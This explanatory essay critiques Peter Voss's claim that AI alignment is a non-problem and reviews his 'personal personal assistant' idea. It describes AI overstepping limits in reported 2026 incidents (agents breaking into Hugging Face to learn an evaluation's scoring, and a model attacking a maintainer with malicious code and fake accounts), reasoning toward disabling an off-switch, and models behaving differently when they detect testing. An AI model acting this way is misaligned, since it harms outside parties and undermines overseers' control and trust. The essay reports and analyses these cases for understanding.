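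In his first Agiledrop interview, Voss worried that "a lot of lottery winners end up being pretty unhappy". The evidence for this is weak. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 winners with 22 people who had not won. The winners were not significantly happier and took less pleasure in everyday things, but this does not show that they were unhappy. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed a much larger group of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had not won them, and the effect did not fade. The gains in happiness and mental health were smaller.

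So Voss is probably too gloomy about sudden wealth. But he is more afraid that people whose identity depends on their work will suffer without it, and we can't learn much about that from the lottery studies, because winners can keep their jobs. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners reduced their earnings only modestly. Most of the prizes were too small to retire on, so this doesn't disprove Voss's guess that at least 80% of people would stop working. It does suggest that many people with a little more freedom work slightly less. Nobody has studied what happens when a whole society loses its jobs at once and gets paid anyway. Voss told Agiledrop that the adjustment would be "traumatic" for many people, but also a nice problem to have.

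### The personal personal personal assistant

Voss told Boom Room that he was even more excited about the assistant than about research or cheaper goods. He usually calls it a "personal personal assistant", and sometimes adds a third "personal", because he has three meanings in mind:

- **Owned by the user.** It serves the user's agenda and not that of "some mega corporation".
- **Tailored to the user.** It learns the person's history, goals, friends and current projects.
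- **Private.** The user controls what it shares, and with whom.

Voss told the Troubadour host that Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant serve the companies behind them, and that people who don't pay for such a service are usually the product. When the host pointed out that he had paid for his phone, Voss conceded that Siri might be a little different.

The assistant would handle chores such as dealing with insurance companies, but Voss cares more about its advice. He describes it as "a little angel on your shoulder". If its owner wanted to end a relationship in a fit of anger, it might suggest sleeping on the decision. He also calls it an exocortex, meaning an extension of the brain's outer layer, though it would not require surgery. He told Bigeye that a keyboard and mouse already connect people to computers pretty well, and that getting knowledge directly into a brain is much harder than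 getting signals out.

This idea predates ChatGPT's success. The show notes on Tech Blog Writer (2021) advertise Aigo itself as "the first *personal* personal assistant". Voss told CXOTalk that Aigo's engine could power either a personal assistant or a robot, and the notes for SaaS Scaled's *The 3 Waves of AI* list all three meanings of "personal".

Aigo's best-known product is a chatbot that belongs to the retailer 1-800-Flowers rather than to the shoppers who use it. It keeps a separate profile for each customer and remembers details such as a purchase of chocolates for a niece. Voss told InTechnology that customers can opt out, but that each company decides how to use the data.

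### Who would own and run it

Voss's solution is to run the assistant on the user's own device. In 2024 he told InTechnology that Aigo's development systems could run on a five-year-old laptop, and that he expected the assistant to run "quite happily on a smartphone-type device." That would make ownership and privacy much easier, since personal data would not have to leave the phone. However, the system on the laptop was not an AGI, and Voss acknowledged that more intelligence would need more computing power. He was relying on computers to keep getting faster and cheaper.

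The leading assistants of 2026 still run mainly in their developers' data centres. They can keep notes about a user, but the developer can change or withdraw the model, and the user cannot take it elsewhere. Voss complained to Boom Room that these companies try to get people addicted, and that people use the models to cheat at school and in job applications. He wants an assistant that asks its owner "why do you want to do this?" Open-weight models, which anyone can download, come closer to what he has in mind. A person with a good enough computer can run one privately and keep using the same version for as long as they like, but it will not permanently learn from them in the way Voss wants.

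Voss's business plans may also conflict with the promise of ownership. He told Boom Room that an assistant able to learn on a phone would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to Apple or Samsung. If one of them bought it, a very large corporation would control the updates and default settings, even if the program ran on the customer's phone. Voss knows the danger, and said in the same interview that selling Siri to Apple killed the spirit of its founders, who had hoped to build something like AGI.

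Morhardt, Intel's host, asked what would happen to people who had no such assistant. Voss said that everyone in the world should have one, and he found ChatGPT encouraging because almost anybody with an internet connection can use it. He expected a basic version for everyone and perhaps a premium price for people who wanted to do research. ChatGPT shows that a company will offer a basic assistant to a huge number of people, but the company can do so because it owns and runs the service, which is the arrangement Voss objects to. A basic assistant also wouldn't give everyone equal power, because a company with a thousand $10,000 machines would have far more intelligence working for it than a person with a phone.

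Voss told Boom Room that much depends on the values of whichever company builds AGI first. He hopes it will be Aigo, and he is looking for an investor who cares about human flourishing and won't try to "win at all costs". But investors can change their minds or sell, as Voss knows from his call-centre company.

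## Why Voss rejects the fear that AI will destroy humanity

Voss worries about who will own AGI, but not that AGI will turn on people. In April 2023 he told Agiledrop that alignment was "a non-problem" and that a machine outfoxing everybody overnight happens only in Hollywood movies. He said he had an opinion on why alignment researchers had got nowhere, then moved on without giving it. His case has to be put together from several conversations, and it rests on five claims:

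1. AGI will have no urge to survive, because nobody has a reason to build one in. He said this on The Troubadour Podcast.
2. An AI that thinks clearly won't make silly mistakes, so more intelligence makes it safer. He said this in his second interview with Agiledrop.
3. Better thinking leads to more moral decisions.
4. No AGI could become overwhelmingly powerful overnight.
5. AGI will be harder to abuse than narrow AI.

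The last three come from the first Agiledrop interview.

### An argument older than ChatGPT

Voss joined this debate very early. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, now MIRI) laid the groundwork for a set of guidelines on building AI that stays benevolent. The Podbean biography *About Peter Voss* lists an essay by Voss on those guidelines and another, *True Morality*, on what he calls rational ethics. This is the view that people can work out morality like a science once they take human flourishing as its purpose.

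In their 2014 interviews, Danaylov and Voss discussed friendly AI, morality, what would motivate an AGI, and *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book about AI ending the human era. The title of the first episode gave Voss's conclusion that more intelligence would be good for mankind. The notes for a 2015 episode of another podcast, Two Beers with Steve, also list weaponised AI as a topic.

His later transcripts also cover motivation, morality and misuse, so his view has probably changed little, though lists of topics are weaker evidence than his own words would be. His emphasis did shift, from discussing philosophy with a futurist in 2014 to arguing against a public campaign to stop AI training in 2023. The 2024 Troubadour conversation hardly touches on danger, since the host wasn't afraid of AI either. That same year, AI and the Future of Work titled its episode *On Making AI Smarter Without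 Harming Humans*, suggesting that it would answer the fear.

Voss told Boom Room in 2026 that much depends on the values of the company that builds AGI first. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that AGI could reason its way to the right morality, since its builders' values would then matter much less.

### Would an assistant want to survive?

Voss told the Troubadour host that emotions fall roughly into two groups. An AGI needs "cognitive emotions", such as surprise, confusion and boredom, to help direct its thinking. It doesn't need "reptile emotions", such as jealousy, hatred, love and lust, which evolved for survival and reproduction and cloud people's judgement. It could recognise anger the way a good psychologist does, without feeling angry. He added that AGIs would have no motivation to flourish themselves.

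This is a good answer to the film villain who hates humans or is afraid to die, but people who study AI risk mostly worry about a system that does harm while pursuing some other goal. Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI Aligning Goals* (2017) attributes the danger to competence rather than malice, and compares it to people flooding an anthill to build a dam. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. On Clearer Thinking, a podcast hosted by Spencer Greenberg, a guest named Connor gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible, which it can't do once somebody has switched it off.

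The arithmetic works for any task. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, no chance if someone switches it off, and a 10% risk of being switched off. Its overall chance of success is 81%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, so a planner that scores its plans only by success will favor disabling it, even without any fear of death.

The argument assumes that nothing in the goal counts against disabling the switch. Voss could reply that people could build an assistant that treats "stop" as one more instruction to carry out. In Digitally Curious' *Navigating the World of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss from Aigo.ai*, he said that the people who design the machines will decide where they want the final say. That may well be possible, but somebody has to work out how to make a very capable planner respect the decision every time, which is a large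 part of what alignment researchers do.

The kind of AGI Voss wants would be harder to oversee than a chatbot. Voss and Jovanović say that intelligent entities must adapt to changing goals and "**proactively** initiate actions". A chatbot answering one question has few intermediate steps to choose, but an autonomous cancer researcher would choose thousands, and nobody would check most of them.

### Understanding a goal and acting on it

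The best-known story about a misread goal is the paperclip maximizer, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised. In it, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

Voss's answer follows from his claim that today's AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough. He loves his Tesla, but says its self-driving software can't handle situations that weren't in its training data. By his reasoning, a smarter car would drive better, and a machine that could really think would know that people who ask it for paperclips don't want to be turned into them.

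He is right about misunderstanding, since even LLMs usually interpret loosely worded requests correctly. But a system can interpret a request correctly and still do something else, just as a salesman on commission may know that a customer doesn't need the extended warranty and sell it anyway. Developers train a system on something they can measure, such as a test score or a user's approval. If that measure differs from what they wanted, a more intelligent system will be better at telling the two apart, but it may still optimize for the measure.

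The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The Most Important Question* (2019) distinguishes two meanings of "rational". Instrumental rationality is skill at finding the means to a given objective. People who call a friend rational often also mean that the friend has sensible objectives. Voss's argument requires AGI to be rational in this broader sense, but his technical work is mostly about learning and problem-solving.

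Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, offers some support for Voss's position. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build into an AI. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A machine that had read their biographies would know roughly what the instruction ruled out. This uses the machine's intelligence to avoid having to write down all of human morality. Developers would still have to make sure that the machine followed the instruction as well as understood it.

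### Does better thinking make for better morals?

Voss illustrates the link between intelligence and morality with the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He told Agiledrop that people make bad decisions for three main reasons, and that all three applied here. Americans reacted emotionally and wanted to hit back at someone. They had bad information about weapons of mass destruction. And they didn't think through whether invading Iraq or Afghanistan would achieve what they wanted, because humans aren't good at logic. He said they would probably have made better decisions if everybody had had an AI assistant.

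This is plausible for the Iraq war. But the example depends on how Voss defines a bad decision. He equates it with an immoral one and describes it as something "you would rather not have done." Many people do terrible things and never regret them. The 9/11 attacks took years of planning, and better information and clearer logic would have helped the planners kill more people.

Voss goes further and claims that an AGI would reach objectivist principles without Ayn Rand. Rand, a Russian-American novelist, held that reason is our only means of knowledge, that each person's proper moral purpose is their own life and happiness, and that government should do little more than protect individual rights. Her philosophy also influenced his technical work. *Essentials of General Intelligence* (Voss, 2007) cites her book on how people form concepts.

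Rand's ethics is an awkward choice for a machine. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), she argued that only living things can have values, because only they can die. She imagined a robot that nothing could harm or destroy, and concluded that it could have no values. Voss's AGI is much like that robot, because it doesn't care whether it survives. If it did adopt Objectivism, it would put its own life first, which Voss says it won't do.

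He avoids this by having the AGI reason on behalf of humans. When the host objected that many philosophies reach different conclusions, Voss replied that the importance of human flourishing "is the given." He said individual freedom follows from this because people need it to flourish. The AGI therefore works out the consequences of a moral purpose that somebody gives it, rather than discovering that purpose itself.

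Bostrom's orthogonality thesis addresses this gap. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, describes it as the idea that an artificial agent's final goals and intelligence are independent. He defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with more or less any goal could exist. One of his examples is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that picks whatever actions it expects to earn the most reward. The definition works whatever the reward is for. This means a real AGI's intelligence can't guarantee good goals, though it doesn't follow that its goals will be bad. Voss could accept this and say that developers will choose good goals, but then he would be relying on the developers.

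Evidence from humans gives Voss little support. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* reports two studies in which people who did better on a cognitive test held several kinds of moral values less strongly. Earlier research had given conflicting results, and a questionnaire about values is weak evidence of how people behave. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett warn against assuming that a better-performing AI is also a safer one.

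Voss's own change of mind about communism is a better test. He told the Troubadour host that it had once sounded reasonable to him, and that he rejected it after seeing the results. An AGI would start with that history, as he pointed out, but it would have no such record for the new situations that AGI creates.

David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who used to work mainly on mathematically verified safeguards, holds the recent view closest to Voss's. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he puts the chance of doom at 5% and hopes that AI systems can recognise shared notions of good and defend them together. But he is talking about systems that are already aligned, and he thinks flawed training could still corrupt them.

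### Two tests that went wrong in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

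These agents sought unauthorised access even though nobody had given them jealousy, hatred or a fear of death. Omohundro's argument predicts this behaviour, because knowing how the scoring works is useful for almost any scored task. The break-in supports what he says about resources better than what he says about survival, since the agents weren't trying to stay switched on.

The other case concerns understanding and morality. In a test the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often judged such an attack harmful.

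The model's moral knowledge did not stop the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that misbehaviour comes from a lack of understanding. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the case doesn't show how it would treat ordinary users.

Voss could reply that these systems are LLMs, not AGI, and that LLMs, as he told InTechnology, have no System 2 to supervise their thinking. A model that condemns an attack when asked but carries it out during a task fits that description fairly well. Voss also said in 2023 that nobody should rely on LLMs for anything critical without a human in the loop. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, as he would expect if more intelligence makes AI safer. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly for that reason.

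This reply has limits, because a supervisor helps only if its goal is to prevent harm, and a system that monitors its own thoughts could also use that ability to hide them. Nobody designed LLMs to break into other companies' computers, either. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Greenberg and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, discuss "alien drives" that emerge because developers grow these systems rather than craft them. Voss wants to craft his, but he also wants it to keep learning permanently while in use. That would make it harder to test before release than an LLM with fixed weights, because its designers would need to know that nothing it learned later could change its goals.

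### Slow routes to catastrophe

Voss told Agiledrop that anyone who has worked in software knows there are "a million ways of things going wrong versus going right." A complex project that fails usually just doesn't work, and nobody dies. He therefore called it impossible for an AGI to become smart enough very quickly to defeat all defences. In their paper, he and Jovanović add that AGIs will have limited time and resources and will often have to work from incomplete or contradictory information.

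Voss is arguing against what researchers call a hard takeoff. His old colleague Ben Goertzel understood SIAI's argument to be that an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design will probably improve itself very fast, with disastrous results. Goertzel rejected that conclusion.

Experience with software does make a smooth overnight leap less likely. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses the same point to argue that there must be far more ways to build an unsafe AGI than a safe one. As Voss says, most of those failures would be harmless because the system wouldn't work at all. Developers see and fix these failures, since they can't sell a product that crashes. A system that works well but has a subtly wrong goal is much more likely to be released.

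Voss has also given reasons to expect fast progress. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) wrote that an AGI must be able to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. His million tireless cancer researchers could also be a million AI researchers. They would have to wait for computers and experiments, so "overnight" is still unlikely, but a few years might be enough.

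Even a slow change could end badly. Companies and armies could hand one decision after another to machines because the machines do the work better, until people could no longer manage without the machines or check what they were doing. People would have more time to notice a problem, but also more reasons to put off dealing with it.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that superintelligence could be dangerous even without a takeover. He thinks the basic problem is the power it would give people, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Voss's argument about software bugs is open to that criticism, so his case depends heavily on his claim about abuse.

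### An assistant that can say no

Voss thinks AGI will be harder to abuse than narrow AI. He told Agiledrop that a country could use a powerful narrow system to break through an enemy's defences and shut down its industry, but that an AGI would help people think things through. Voss agreed when his host, Tim Butara, suggested that the more intelligent a system is, the less its creators' decisions can have a bad influence on it.

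But he also wants a personal assistant that its owner controls and that serves the owner's agenda. Suppose the owner wants help making a biological weapon. If the assistant helps, AGI is easier to abuse than any earlier technology, because it gives the owner the skills of a team of experts. If it refuses, it is following values that override its owner's, and somebody has to choose those values and make sure the assistant keeps to them.

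Voss comes closest to dealing with this in the Digitally Curious interview, where he said that an AI should alert people when they act against the values it has learned. A warning might well stop someone who is briefly angry, but it won't stop someone who has thought the plan through and still wants to do it. The sensible answer is an assistant that serves its owner within limits, as a good lawyer does. To adopt that, Voss would have to give up his claim that alignment is a non-problem, but little else.

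### The six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Voss told Agiledrop that the idea made no sense.

Voss began by saying that some of the people who signed the letter believed AI would kill everyone, some were technophobes, some wanted the moral high ground, and many were probably competitors hoping to catch up with OpenAI. He had some grounds for suspecting competitors, since Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI, a rival company. But people who signed in order to catch up with OpenAI could still be right about the danger. Yudkowsky, whom Voss named as a believer in doom, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

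His practical objections were better. He argued that a pause would delay the benefits of AI and give China time to catch up, and that new rules always have unintended side effects. He didn't think misinformation justified a pause either, because people already live with government propaganda, drug advertising and Photoshop. He preferred tools such as Twitter's community notes, which let users add corrections to misleading posts.

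He also said that nobody could enforce a pause on software, since small teams were already matching GPT-3.5 with a hundredth of the computing power. But the letter covered only models stronger than GPT-4, which very few companies could afford to train, and Voss conceded that somebody might be able to monitor the bigger teams.

If Voss is right about LLMs, a pause would have delayed some useful products but not AGI. It might even have shifted money and researchers to cognitive AI. He didn't make that argument, perhaps because in April 2023 he still praised GPT-4.

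### Twenty years and "zero progress"

Voss's last objection was that six months couldn't solve alignment anyway. He said safety researchers had worked on it for 20 years, lately with hundreds of millions of dollars, and "made zero progress really". He added that Yudkowsky admitted as much. The 20-year figure is about right, since *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the first formal work on AI existential safety to the 2000s.

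"Zero progress" was already wrong in 2023 if alignment means getting an AI to do what its users intend. Engineers had learned to train a model towards the answers that people ranked highest. OpenAI's *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same method helped make ChatGPT usable, and Voss was very impressed by ChatGPT.

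The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* lists this method among the main current safety techniques, along with deliberate attempts to make models misbehave and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. Safety research has produced results since Voss spoke. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. Here too, the model had become better at detecting that it was being tested, which may explain part of the drop.

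Some of the people most afraid of AI would agree with Voss about the lack of progress, by which they mean progress in controlling a machine much smarter than its makers. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a postmortem from December 2024, argues that most researchers work on easy problems and neglect those that could decide whether humanity survives. Shapira, in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, predicts that today's methods will fail when superintelligence arrives. People with this fear conclude that the world is in great danger, whereas Voss concludes that there was never much of a problem. Twenty years without a solution fits either conclusion, but the incidents of July 2026 make it difficult to believe that the problem is imaginary.
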